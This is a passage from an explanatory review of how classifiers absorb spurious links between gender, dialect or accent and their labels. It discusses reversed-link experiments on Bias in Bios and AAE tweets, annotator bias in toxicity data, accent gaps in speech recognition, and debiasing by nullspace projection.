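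Harder biographies, garbled edits and poor training can all lower the AUROC, but only towards 0.5, because they remove useful information. An AUROC of 0.271 means the model ranks the attorney as the more likely paralegal in about 73% of attorney–paralegal pairs. It can do that consistently only if it uses a feature that does distinguish the two occupations but associates it with the wrong one. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because with 291 biographies per occupation the sampling error of a single AUROC is only about 0.02.

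Gender is the obvious candidate, since the researchers reversed its link to occupation. But the models had also learned a good deal about legal work. When Matton and colleagues averaged each model's predictions over a male and a female version of every biography, AUROC on the reversed set rose to 0.913 for whole-text training and 0.945 for answer-only training, without retraining.

A classifier that relies on gender can still score well above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, when the link is reversed. Whether it falls below 0.5 depends on how clearly the descriptions of work indicate the occupation and how completely the test reverses the link. A better check is to compare the classifier's scores on the same biographies with the genders arranged differently, or to compare it with a model trained on balanced data.

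Most biographies in the reversed set were edited, which weakens the test. Only 48 of the 291 test paralegals were men, but the reversed set required 276 male paralegals. The researchers therefore used a language model to rewrite 228 female paralegals' biographies as men's and 228 male attorneys' biographies as women's. Edited biographies make up 78% of the reversed set but only 11% of the linked set. If the edits left traces that caused the models to make errors, part of the drop would be unrelated to gender.

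The balanced-training models give some idea of how large this effect could be. On the same tests, their AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower on the reversed set than on the linked set. This is an imperfect control, because about a third of their training biographies were also edited, so they were better adapted to edited text. But edits were equally common in both occupations, so while they could make attorneys and paralegals harder to tell apart, it is hard to see how they could reverse the ranking.

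### Models with no fine-tuning

The same six models can classify the biographies from an instruction alone, without fine-tuning. Used this way, their average AUROC fell from 0.814 on the linked set to 0.762 on the reversed set. They did much worse than the fine-tuned versions on the linked set but much better on the reversed set.

The small drop suggests that the models already associated gender with these occupations, but the effect of editing the text matters more here because the drop is so much smaller. Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender altered the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing a sentence altered them in 14.1%. The first figure alone is therefore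 poor evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

The same comparison on Bias in Bios did show an effect of gender beyond that of paraphrasing. The effect was small but statistically clear, with a consistent direction that random sensitivity to wording would not produce. This suggests that part of the drop from 0.814 to 0.762 reflects real reliance on gender. But the models trained on balanced data lost up to 0.02 on the same sets, so editing could account for some of the 0.05 drop.

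### How strong does the link have to be?

Matton and colleagues repeated the experiment with weaker links. In each case, they tested the models on data with the training link reversed. The last column of the table is a rough prediction from the log-odds formula.

| Link in training | Whole text | Answer only | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.89 |
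| 95% | 0.271 | 0.378 | 0.49 |

Most of the damage occurs between 75% and 95%, and the prediction helps to explain why. Suppose that content alone gives an AUROC of 0.95, and that the log-odds from content follow a normal distribution within each occupation. For the log-odds to correspond to accurate probabilities, their variance within each occupation must equal the distance between the two occupations' averages. An AUROC of 0.95 implies that this distance is 5.41. The log-odds from content for a random paralegal will therefore exceed those for a random attorney by 5.41 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.29.

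With a 95% link, $\lambda$ is 2.94 for women and −2.94 for men. In about 90% of the pairs in the reversed set, the paralegal is a man and the attorney is a woman, so gender changes the difference by −5.89. The average difference in these pairs becomes 5.41 − 5.89 = −0.48, and the classifier ranks about 44% of them correctly. Across all pairs, the AUROC is 0.49. With a 75% link, gender changes the difference by only −2.20, too little to cancel the effect of the content, and does so in just 56% of pairs.

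The measured scores at 95% are lower than predicted, but this is not clear evidence that the models give gender more weight than the formula prescribes. The prediction is very sensitive to how well the models classify from content alone. If that score were 0.91 instead of 0.95, the predicted score would be 0.27, almost exactly the result for whole-text training. The whole-text models scored 0.913 once the effect of gender was cancelled out, so their result at 95% needs no further explanation. For the same reason, the difference between whole-text training (0.271) and answer-only training (0.378) is weak evidence that whole-text training causes more reliance on gender. The order was also reversed at 75%, where the answer-only models did worse, and the researchers trained each model only once per setting.

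The 75% row is also closer to the real data. In the original training portion of Bias in Bios, 973 paralegals are women and 173 are men, while 8,105 attorneys are women and 13,064 are men. The odds that a paralegal is a woman are about nine times the odds that an attorney is. A 75% link also gives a ratio of nine (3 to 1 against 1 to 3), whereas a 95% link gives 361. If a model trained on the original data for these two occupations follows the log-odds formula, it should give gender about as much weight as the models in the 75% row did.

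### Ten pairs of occupations

Grunenwald and colleagues reversed the link for ten pairs of occupations, each made up of a mostly male occupation and a mostly female one. They selected real biographies, without rewriting them, so that gender matched the occupation's majority gender for 99% of people in one part of the training data and 80% in the other. Standard training pooled the two parts. The test contained only people of the minority gender in their occupation, such as female physicians and male nurses.

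Their classifier was much simpler than a fine-tuned language model. They used DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to turn each biography into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear boundary between the two occupations. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

| Similar occupations | Accuracy | Dissimilar occupations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney / paralegal | 8.4% | Rapper / psychologist | 39.8% |
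| Professor / psychologist | 22.5% | DJ / nurse | 47.1% |
| Chiropractor / psychologist | 33.9% | Rapper / nurse | 52.7% |
| Physician / nurse | 35.0% | DJ / paralegal | 74.9% |
| Chiropractor / nurse | 41.9% | Rapper / paralegal | 77.3% |
| **Average** | **28.3%** | **Average** | **58.4%** |

The overall average was 43.35%, and seven of the ten pairs scored below the 50% expected from guessing. A training method designed to discard unstable links raised the average to 78.78%, so here too the biographies contained enough information for much better predictions.

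For attorneys and paralegals, the classifier was wrong about eleven times out of twelve. This result can't be compared directly with the language models' 29.2% and 38.6%, because this test includes no one who follows the original link between gender and occupation, the classifier is simpler, and the training labels contain deliberate errors.

Using real people avoids traces left by editing, but men and women in the same occupation may do different work. Such differences cannot explain the other experiment's results, because its edits changed only names, pronouns and similar markers. The two designs have different weaknesses, but in both, accuracy on attorneys and paralegals was well below chance.

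### Why flipped labels matter

Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels at random because the vocabulary of an occupation is so informative that a classifier would otherwise have tended to rely on it rather than on gender. They left the test labels correct.

The flips make learning about the work less useful for fitting the training data. With correct labels, a classifier that understood every biography perfectly would match all of the training labels, and the gender-only rule would match about 90%. After the flips, the perfect classifier would match only 75% and the gender-only rule about 70%, assuming that the two parts of the training data are the same size and that the flips came after the biographies were selected. The advantage of using content therefore shrinks from about ten percentage points to five. By the description-length argument, a classifier then needs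 more examples before the harder, content-based rule becomes worth learning.

There are no matching results for the ten pairs with correct labels, so the size of the effect of flipping labels on the biographies is unknown. The effect was large in the researchers' other datasets. In one set of experiments, they created the link by selecting texts, much as they did with the biographies. Classifiers trained the standard way on correct labels scored 54.2% on film genres and 75.4% on news topics after the reversal. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, the scores fell to 12.6% and 36.6%.

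The 43.35% average therefore comes from classifiers trained on much worse data than most developers would knowingly use, and the same classifiers would probably have done better with correct labels. But the flipped labels don't explain everything, because the fine-tuned language models did worse than guessing even without deliberate label errors.

### Similar work makes gender more useful

Every pair had the same proportion of flipped labels, so comparisons between pairs are more informative than the scores themselves. To measure how similar two occupations were, Grunenwald and colleagues averaged the numbers DistilBERT produced for up to 300 biographies from each occupation and calculated the distance between the averages. Of the 160 pairs they ranked, attorney and paralegal were the closest, and rapper and nurse were the furthest apart.

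Paralegals appear in three of the ten pairs, and accuracy depended heavily on the other occupation. It was 8.4% when the classifier had to distinguish paralegals from attorneys, but 74.9% with DJs and 77.3% with rappers. A biography that mentions contracts and court filings could belong to an attorney or a paralegal, but is unlikely to belong to a rapper.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' earlier experiment, which swapped the gender words in each biography, fits this pattern. For each biography that the classifier got right only after the swap, they recorded the wrong occupation it had chosen before. For men, the most prominent error was labelling paralegals as attorneys, followed by labelling interior designers as architects. For women, the errors included labelling surgeons as physicians, but the most prominent was labelling rappers as models, two jobs that have little in common.

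Similarity doesn't fully explain the reversal results either. Rapper and nurse are the most distant pair, yet accuracy was only 52.7%, well below the scores for the two pairs that combine a musician and a paralegal. Accuracy was also lower for rapper and psychologist than for chiropractor and nurse, which are much more alike. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that their distance measure compares only the averages of two occupations. It doesn't capture how much biographies vary within each occupation, or how often they contain explicit signs of gender.

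The number of possible answers may matter too. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to choose among six occupations from several fields. Its accuracy was 89.7% on linked data and 70.6% after the reversal, compared with about 17% for guessing. Only 25.6% of its answers followed the reversed gender cue. With six options, gender can at best narrow the choice to a few occupations, so the classifier must use the description of the work to choose among them. The experiment was run only once. Its occupations were also easier to tell apart than attorneys and paralegals, so it can't separate the effect of having more options from the effect of having more distinct ones.

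## What happens when dialect or accent signals race?

Most of the explicit signs of gender in a biography are a few names and pronouns, which researchers can swap without changing the rest of the text. Dialect is harder to separate from content because it affects spelling, grammar and vocabulary. African American English (AAE), which millions of Americans speak, has its own consistent rules. For example, "I be out every Friday" describes a habit, and the Standard American English (SAE) equivalent is "I'm usually out on Fridays". If a classifier learns to associate such features with a label, it will treat AAE speakers differently even without a record of their race.

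### How the tweets got their dialect and sentiment labels

The main controlled experiments use tweets from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Twitter accounts do not normally state the user's race, so the researchers inferred dialect from where people tweeted and which words they used. They took 59.2 million geotagged messages that 2.8 million US users sent in 2013. They matched each message to a census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and looked up the percentages of residents who were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these percentages over each user's messages to get four numbers per user.

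They then fitted a statistical model with four vocabularies, one for each census category. The model treats each message as a mixture of the four, in proportions that tend to resemble the user's census numbers. The words can override the location, so a tweet from someone in a mostly Black neighbourhood can still get a low AAE score if it contains none of the words typical of such neighbourhoods.

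Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against what linguists already knew about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "talmbout" for "talking about", all but one were more strongly associated with the vocabulary of Black neighbourhoods than with the other vocabularies. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in tweets by users whose language matched that vocabulary as in tweets by users whose language matched the white one.

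Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, added sentiment labels to tweets. They drew up lists of happy and sad emoji, kept tweets with emoji from only one list, labelled each tweet accordingly and deleted the emoji. A classifier then has to predict from the remaining words which kind of emoji the tweet contained. Elazar and Goldberg also kept only tweets whose dialect category had a probability above 80%.

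These labels only approximate the sentiment of a tweet. People use emoji ironically, and the remaining words can be ambiguous. For example, the classifier's prediction didn't match the label for "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy." Even with no link between dialect and sentiment, accuracy was only 67.4%.

The dialect label is also a poor guide to an individual's race. A Black author who tweets in SAE would not be in the AAE group, while a white author who uses AAE words might be. Blodgett and colleagues call their census numbers a "rough proxy" for the author and the neighbourhood. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) later compared AAE scores with the race that Twitter users reported in a survey, and found a correlation of only 0.21 between a high AAE score and being African American.

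The label makes dialect unusually easy to detect because the words in a tweet help define the AAE category. A classifier that Elazar and Goldberg trained to predict the category was right 83.9% of the time, and they describe the data as an extreme case. Experiments on these tweets therefore show how classifiers treat text with strong AAE features, not how they treat Black people in general.

### Strengthening the link between dialect and sentiment

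*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used this set-up to control the link between dialect and sentiment. It kept the numbers of happy and sad tweets equal, and the numbers of AAE and SAE tweets equal, and changed only the share of each dialect within each sentiment. In the strongest setting, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in AAE. The classifier was built on DeepMoji, a network that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emoji. The table gives the classifier's results before any debiasing, along with two estimates.

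| AAE share of happy tweets | Accuracy | True positive rate gap | Estimated accuracy, balanced test | Estimated accuracy, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 19 points | 76% | 76% |
| 60% | 78% | 29 points | 75% | 72% |
| 70% | 81% | 38 points | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 45 points | 71% | 57% |

As the link became stronger, accuracy rose by eight points while the gap between the dialects more than doubled. A developer who looked only at accuracy would think the classifier was improving.

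The estimates assume that the gap was equally large for happy and sad tweets and that the test data had the same link as the training data. If the gap was equally large for both, the test data in the 80% setting cannot have been balanced. With a 45-point gap, accuracy on balanced data could be at most 77.5% (100% in the favoured dialect and 55% in the other), but the measured accuracy was 84%. Under both assumptions, the classifier in that setting was right about 93% of the time when a tweet followed the link and 48% of the time when it did not.

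The log-odds formula predicts the accuracies better than the gaps. If content alone gives an accuracy of 76% and its log-odds again follow a normal distribution, the formula predicts accuracies of 77%, 80% and 84% for the three linked settings, close to the measured 78%, 81% and 84%. It predicts gaps of 0, 18, 36 and 56 points for the four settings, but the measured gap is larger than the formula predicts when there is no link and smaller when the link is strongest.

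Uncertainty about the dialect could explain the shortfall at 80%. The formula assumes that the classifier identifies the dialect of every tweet correctly, but even a classifier trained to do this makes mistakes. If a tweet has only a few AAE features, the adjustment for dialect should be smaller.

The link is absent at 50%, so the 19-point gap there must have another cause. AAE and SAE tweets with the same label may differ in more than dialect. For example, AAE and SAE writers might use the same emoji for different purposes, or DeepMoji might work better on one group's expressions of sadness. The gap grew steadily as AAE became more common among the happy tweets, which suggests that the classifier already leaned towards labelling AAE tweets as happy.

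Elazar and Goldberg found that a stronger link between dialect and sentiment also leaves more information about dialect in a classifier's representations. They trained sentiment classifiers on balanced tweets and on tweets with an 80% link, then trained a second network to predict dialect from those representations. Its accuracy was 64.5% when the sentiment classifier had been trained on balanced tweets and 73.5% when it had been trained with the link. They trained and tested the second network on balanced data, so it could not succeed by inferring dialect from sentiment. A classifier may not use all the information in its representations, so the growing gap in Ravfogel and colleagues' results is better evidence that a classifier relies on dialect.

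### Reversing the link in training

In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) varied the share of happy training tweets written in African American English (AAE) from 20% to 80%. AAE was linked to sadness at 20%, had no link to either emotion at 50%, and was linked to happiness at 80%. They tested every classifier on the same balanced set of tweets. With standard training, both accuracy and the true positive rate gap varied greatly with the strength of the link.

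The experiments on attorneys and paralegals kept the classifier the same and changed the mix of people in the test, whereas here each training mix produces a new classifier and the test stays the same. In the log-odds formula, the adjustment $\lambda$ for an AAE tweet rises from −1.39 at 20%, through zero, to +1.39 at 80%, with positive values favouring "happy". The classifier should therefore mislabel more of the happy AAE tweets near 20% and more of the sad ones near 80%.

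When two classifiers are trained on data with different links between dialect and label but tested on the same tweets, the test tweets can't explain a difference in their results. Such a difference is good evidence that the training link causes the reliance on dialect. But a balanced test will not show the dramatic failures of a test that reverses the link, since even a rule that looked only at dialect would get half of the balanced test right.

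Han and colleagues found that the standard classifier had a smaller gap when AAE made up 40% of the happy training tweets than when it made up 50%, although classifiers should be fairest at 50%, where dialect carries no information about the label. This fits the gap Ravfogel and colleagues measured without a link. If the classifier already leans towards labelling AAE tweets as happy, a weak training link in the other direction would partly cancel that lean. In another experiment, Han and colleagues removed the link and varied only the share of happy tweets, and the gaps were still about 10 to 18 points, even though most of the classifiers had some form of bias correction.

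They also reversed the link between gender and occupation in the Bias in Bios training data, so that each occupation's majority gender became its minority. The test biographies kept the original link, the opposite of the one in training. Fairness and accuracy both fell substantially. Some of the fall in accuracy was probably unrelated to gender, because the experiment also made common occupations rare in training.

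### When annotators create the link

In the sentiment experiments, researchers set how often each dialect appeared with each label. In datasets for detecting toxic language, the people who label the examples can unintentionally create a link between dialect and label. Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by paid online workers, one from 2017 with about 25,000 tweets and one from 2018 with about 100,000. A tweet's AAE score had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the 2017 data and 0.35 with "abusive" in the 2018 data.

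The correlation could have several causes. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, point out that the collectors of the 2017 data searched Twitter for words from a list of hate speech terms. Some of those words are common in everyday AAE, so the search returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets. Annotators may then have read ordinary conversation as offensive because they were unfamiliar with the dialect.

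Sap and colleagues tested the second explanation by asking workers to rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each version of the task. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect or were told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings of AAE tweets. This fell to 33.1% for workers who saw the dialect and 30.1% for those told to consider race.

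The same words therefore got different labels depending on what annotators knew about the author. The experiment doesn't establish which labels were right. Of the workers, 75% were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

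Classifiers trained on such labels learn the association. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets from the same source. The false alarm rate in the table is the share of tweets not labeled "offensive" (2017) or "abusive" (2018) that the classifier wrongly labeled that way.

| Training data | Measure | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
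| 2017 | False alarm rate | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 2018 | False alarm rate | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

On the 2017 data, the classifier was more accurate for AAE tweets even though it wrongly flagged almost half of the inoffensive ones. This can happen when annotators labelled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive. Suppose 940 of 1,000 AAE tweets are labelled offensive and the classifier gets 97% of those right. If it wrongly flags 28 of the other 60, its accuracy on all 1,000 is still about 94%.

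The errors on white-aligned tweets tended to go the other way. In the 2018 data, the classifier wrongly treated 30.5% of white-aligned tweets with a negative label (spam, abusive or hateful) as normal, compared with 4.2% of AAE tweets. A link between dialect and label should produce this pattern, since AAE features push the prediction towards "abusive" and SAE features push it away.

The same pattern appeared in new tweets. The classifier trained on the 2017 data gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. For users who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. This difference is smaller, as one would expect if the classifier responds to dialect, because many African Americans don't tweet in AAE. The new tweets had no correct labels to compare against, so Sap and colleagues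 had to assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

Davidson and colleagues found similar results with five datasets and much simpler classifiers that used only words and short phrases. The classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled 17.3% of AAE-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets offensive. One of the datasets came from feminist and anti-racism activists rather than online workers. The classifier trained on it still labelled AAE-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% against 1.2%).

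Differences in vocabulary explain part of this. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained a particular swear word or slur, most of the differences shrank and a few changed direction. Among tweets with a variant of the n-word that African Americans often use harmlessly, the 2017 classifier labelled white-aligned tweets as hate speech more often than AAE-aligned ones (64.5% against 57.8%), but it still labelled AAE-aligned tweets as offensive more often. Davidson and colleagues caution that they had no true labels for abuse or race, so they cannot rule out real differences in how much abuse the two sets of tweets contained.

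Comparing phrases with the same meaning avoids that problem, because differences in topic can't explain the scores. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective, a toxicity detector from a Google sister company, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless. A few hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens.

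### Why a test scored against biased labels can miss the bias

Developers usually score a classifier against labels from the same annotators who labelled the training data. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless AAE tweets and 1,000 harmless SAE tweets, and annotators wrongly mark 300 of the AAE tweets and 50 of the SAE tweets as offensive. A classifier that copies the annotators exactly would score 100% in both dialects, with no measured false alarms, even though it flags 30% of the harmless AAE tweets and 5% of the harmless SAE tweets.

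A better classifier, which flags none of these tweets, would score 70% on AAE and 95% on SAE, so it would appear less accurate and less fair. Worst-group accuracy would also rank the two classifiers in the wrong order, because the better one would be marked wrong on every tweet labelled "offensive". Balancing or reversing the test set would not fix this, since they change the size of each group but leave its wrong labels unchanged.

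Sap and colleagues found a large difference even when they used the annotators' labels, because the classifier flagged many AAE tweets that the annotators had not marked as offensive. The true difference may well be larger, because a harmless tweet that an annotator wrongly marked as offensive does not count as a false alarm when the classifier flags it too.

One remedy is to ask people who know the dialect to label the test data. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, did this for emotion detection with 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area. They scored each tweet by its concentration of AAE features (they call the dialect African American Vernacular English), so their measure doesn't depend on the author's neighbourhood. For tweets with many such features, only African American annotators fluent in the dialect decided the correct labels.

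SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few features of African American English (AAE) and 60% of those with many. Dorn and colleagues tested seven models, and the four best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, all had false anger rates more than twice as high on AAE. GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often on AAE. For joy, anger and disgust, the four models agreed more with annotators who did not speak AAE than with those who did. Two features that involve swearing or slurs influenced the models and the annotators who did not speak AAE more than they influenced the AAE speakers.

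The AAE-speaking annotators reported more emotion of almost every kind than outsiders did, including anger. The exception was disgust, which outsiders reported more often in AAE tweets. The two groups therefore disagree largely about which tweets are angry, and it would be too simple to conclude that models copy outsiders who see anger everywhere.

The study is also small. Only three annotators were fluent in AAE, and tweets with many AAE features had one or two annotators each, compared with an average of 3.4 for the other tweets. Labels from fewer people are noisier, which could raise the measured error rates on AAE. But noise alone would not easily explain why false detections of anger rose while false detections of joy fell. The study used ready-made models, so its results do not show which part of the training data caused the errors.

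Biased labels can also affect later systems, because a filter that links a dialect to toxicity can reduce the amount of that dialect in training data. In a review of recent research, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that automatic quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE from the text used to train language models. AAE makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. The paper also cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are on average about 4% less accurate on AAE texts.

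### Accented speech: too little data or a misleading link?

Speech systems make more errors on some accents than others, but this alone does not mean that they use accent as a shortcut. They may have had too little training data to learn how people with a particular accent pronounce words, which produces a different pattern of errors from a misleading link between accent and label.

Suppose a call centre uses a classifier to tell angry callers from calm ones (the numbers here are invented). Half the callers have accent A and half have accent B. In one case, the developers had too few recordings of accent B. In the other, they had plenty, but 90% of the callers with accent B were angry and 90% of those with accent A were calm.

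| Group | Accuracy with too few recordings of B | Accuracy with B linked to anger |
|---|---|---|
| Accent A, calm | 95% | 97% |
| Accent A, angry | 95% | 60% |
| Accent B, calm | 75% | 60% |
| Accent B, angry | 75% | 97% |
| **All callers, 90% link** | **85%** | **93%** |
| **All callers, link reversed** | **85%** | **64%** |

If the training data has too few recordings of accent B, the classifier does worse on that accent whether the caller is calm or angry, so reversing the link between accent and anger makes no difference. More recordings of accent B would help. If the training data instead links accent B with anger, the classifier does badly on calm callers with accent B and angry callers with accent A, and reversing the link lowers its accuracy sharply. The developers would then need recordings of those two groups, since more data with the same link would only reinforce it.

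The two problems can also occur together. The log-odds formula implies that a link does more damage when the content is less informative. A system that can't reliably make out what people with a certain accent are saying is therefore likely to rely more on the accent itself.

Most of the recent evidence on accents comes from speech recognition. Accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) tested an open speech recogniser, Wav2Vec2, on 100 recordings for each of seven accents. Its word error rate was 19.4% for American speakers, 39.4% for Welsh speakers and 40.7% for Indian speakers. The speakers recorded different sentences on their own equipment, so accent may not account for the whole difference.

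Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, removed one of these complications by using an archive in which everyone reads the same English passage. The speech recogniser HuBERT had a word error rate of 12.0% for native Spanish speakers and 3.3% for native English speakers. The gap between the two groups was 11.0 percentage points for a larger version of Wav2Vec2 but only 2.7 for OpenAI's Whisper. The test included only 36 native Spanish speakers, and recording quality may still have varied.

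Because the words are the same for everyone, accent can't predict the correct answer in this test. A recogniser also seems unlikely to learn a strong link between an accent and particular words in training, so a lack of suitable training speech is the more natural explanation. Whisper's smaller gap fits this, since it was trained on a very large and varied collection of recordings, but it also differs from the other two recognisers in design.

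Bourrel and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could detect a speaker's accent from the recognisers' internal representations. This doesn't show that accent information causes the errors, because sex was much easier to detect than accent, yet word error rates differed far less between men and women. In a large collection of volunteers' recordings, the difference between men and women ranged from 0.8 to 3.5 points across the three recognisers, compared with 3.2 to 16.4 points between Indian and English accents.

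A speech recogniser may need accent information to interpret sounds correctly. When Parekh partly removed this information from Wav2Vec2's representations, the average word error rate rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best- and worst-recognised accents grew from 21.3 to 21.7 points. These changes are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they don't suggest that accent was a harmful shortcut.

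Misleading links are more likely in tasks that sort speakers into categories, such as detecting an emotion or an illness. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that a speaker's age, gender or accent can be correlated with the category. When the link comes from recording conditions, developers can sometimes find it by training a classifier on only the silent parts of the recordings. If the classifier can predict the category from silence, the category is correlated with the microphone or the room. This check cannot detect a link with accent, because accent is present only in speech.

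Studies of accent must also prevent classifiers from using the speaker's identity as a shortcut. *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (2026) notes that if the same people appear in the training and test data, a classifier can recognise their voices instead of learning their accents. An experiment on accent and anger would therefore need different speakers in training and testing, with enough calm and angry speakers of each accent.

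No published speech experiment seems to have deliberately reversed a link between accent and a label. The evidence on reversal comes from written dialect, where Han and colleagues reversed the link in the training data rather than the test data.

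## Does removing the attribute from the text or from the model's representation help?

Much of the gender information in a biography is in a few words. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed each subject's first name and eleven other words (he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms), then retrained their classifiers for 28 occupations. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the gaps between men and women narrowed, but the classifiers still tended to miss more of whichever gender was rarer in an occupation. The correlation between an occupation's percentage of women and its gap in true positive rate fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the classifier that used a list of words, from 0.82 to 0.74 for the neural network, and from 0.86 to 0.71 for the classifier that averaged word vectors (lists of numbers that represent how each word is typically used).

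The log-odds formula suggests why deletion helps only partly. After the deletion, a network could still infer gender correctly about 68% of the time. If the leftover words act as a single clue with that reliability, and 95% of paralegals are women and 95% of attorneys are men, the clue indicates "woman" for 66.2% of paralegals and 33.8% of attorneys. The best predictor therefore adjusts its log-odds by log(0.662/0.338), or about 0.67, instead of 2.94. If the content alone gives a female attorney's true label a probability of 0.90, the clue lowers it to 0.82 when it indicates "woman", compared with 0.32 when her pronouns were in the text. Real biographies are less uniform, since a word like "husband" reveals much more about gender than most of the other leftover words.

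The neural network also seemed to compensate for the missing words. When De-Arteaga and colleagues trained it without the explicit gender words, it gave more attention weight to "women" in every occupation, though attention weights are only a rough guide to what a network uses. The researchers then gave the same network biographies with the pronouns left in. It put a great deal of weight on "she", a word that had never appeared in its training biographies. They attribute this to the ready-made word vectors the network started from, which already held information about "she". A developer who deletes gender words from the training data therefore has to delete them from every later input too.

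Deletion is even less practical for dialect, because it would mean rewriting the whole text. An alternative is to remove the attribute from the model's representation and leave the text unchanged.

### Removing one direction at a time

An early way to do this was to train the classifier against an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the attribute from the representation. Elazar and Goldberg found that a newly trained network could often still recover the attribute after the adversary had failed. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a simpler method, iterative nullspace projection, which works as follows:

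1. Train a linear predictor of the attribute on the representations. It scores each vector by a weighted sum of its numbers, and the weights define a direction $w$.
2. Remove that direction from every vector. If $w$ has length one, each vector $x$ becomes $x-(w\cdot x)\,w$. The predictor now gives every example the same score, so it is useless.
3. Train a new predictor on the changed vectors and remove its direction as well.
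4. Stop when no linear predictor does better than always guessing the more common value.

Repeating the removal matters because gender is spread over many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, with the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. After they removed ten hand-chosen directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", a linear classifier could still tell the two sets apart 80.7% of the time. When they removed ten learned directions instead, this fell to 54.4%.

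Before any removal, the linear classifier was right 100% of the time, partly because the researchers had selected the words by their position along the line between "he" and "she". After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than guessing. A small nonlinear network trained on the same vectors still reached 85.0%.

An artificial example shows how both results can be true. Suppose half the men have the vector (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1), while half the women have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). The average is (0, 0) for both genders, so a linear predictor trained in the usual way learns to ignore both numbers. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman, so a network that can multiply them recovers gender perfectly.

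Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, found that nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender from word vectors after their linear method had removed 30 directions. They also built a version that removes particular kinds of nonlinear information. It reduced recovery by classifiers of the same kinds to roughly chance, but offers no guarantee against other kinds. A failed attempt at recovery is weak evidence that the information is gone, because Ravfogel and colleagues' small network recovered gender from vectors on which another type of nonlinear classifier did no better than guessing.

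Linear removal may be enough for a classifier, because most neural classifiers end in a linear layer that turns the last representation into a decision. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network normally, froze everything except this layer, removed the attribute from the vectors that reach it, and retrained the layer on the changed vectors.

### The repaired tweet classifiers

Ravfogel and colleagues applied this repair to their tweet classifiers. Where dialect had no link to sentiment, it changed little. In the strongest setting, where 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English (AAE), it cut the gap between dialects from 45 points to 15 but also lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Some loss was inevitable, because dialect helped predict sentiment in the linked data. But accuracy fell below the 76% scored by the classifier trained without any link, so the repair also removed information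 about sentiment.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on test tweets balanced for both sentiment and dialect. They compared nullspace projection with their own spectral method. That method finds the directions that vary most closely with the attribute and removes only a few of them, two in this experiment. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the true positive rate gap in points.

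| AAE share of happy training tweets | No repair | Nullspace projection | Spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76%, 14 | 76%, 12 | 76%, 11 |
| 60% | 75%, 22 | 75%, 19 | 75%, 9 |
| 70% | 74%, 31 | 74%, 26 | 74%, 11 |
| 80% | 72%, 40 | 52%, 1 | 72%, 18 |

The accuracies without repair are all within one percentage point of the balanced-test estimates calculated earlier from Ravfogel and colleagues' results, which supports the assumptions behind those estimates.

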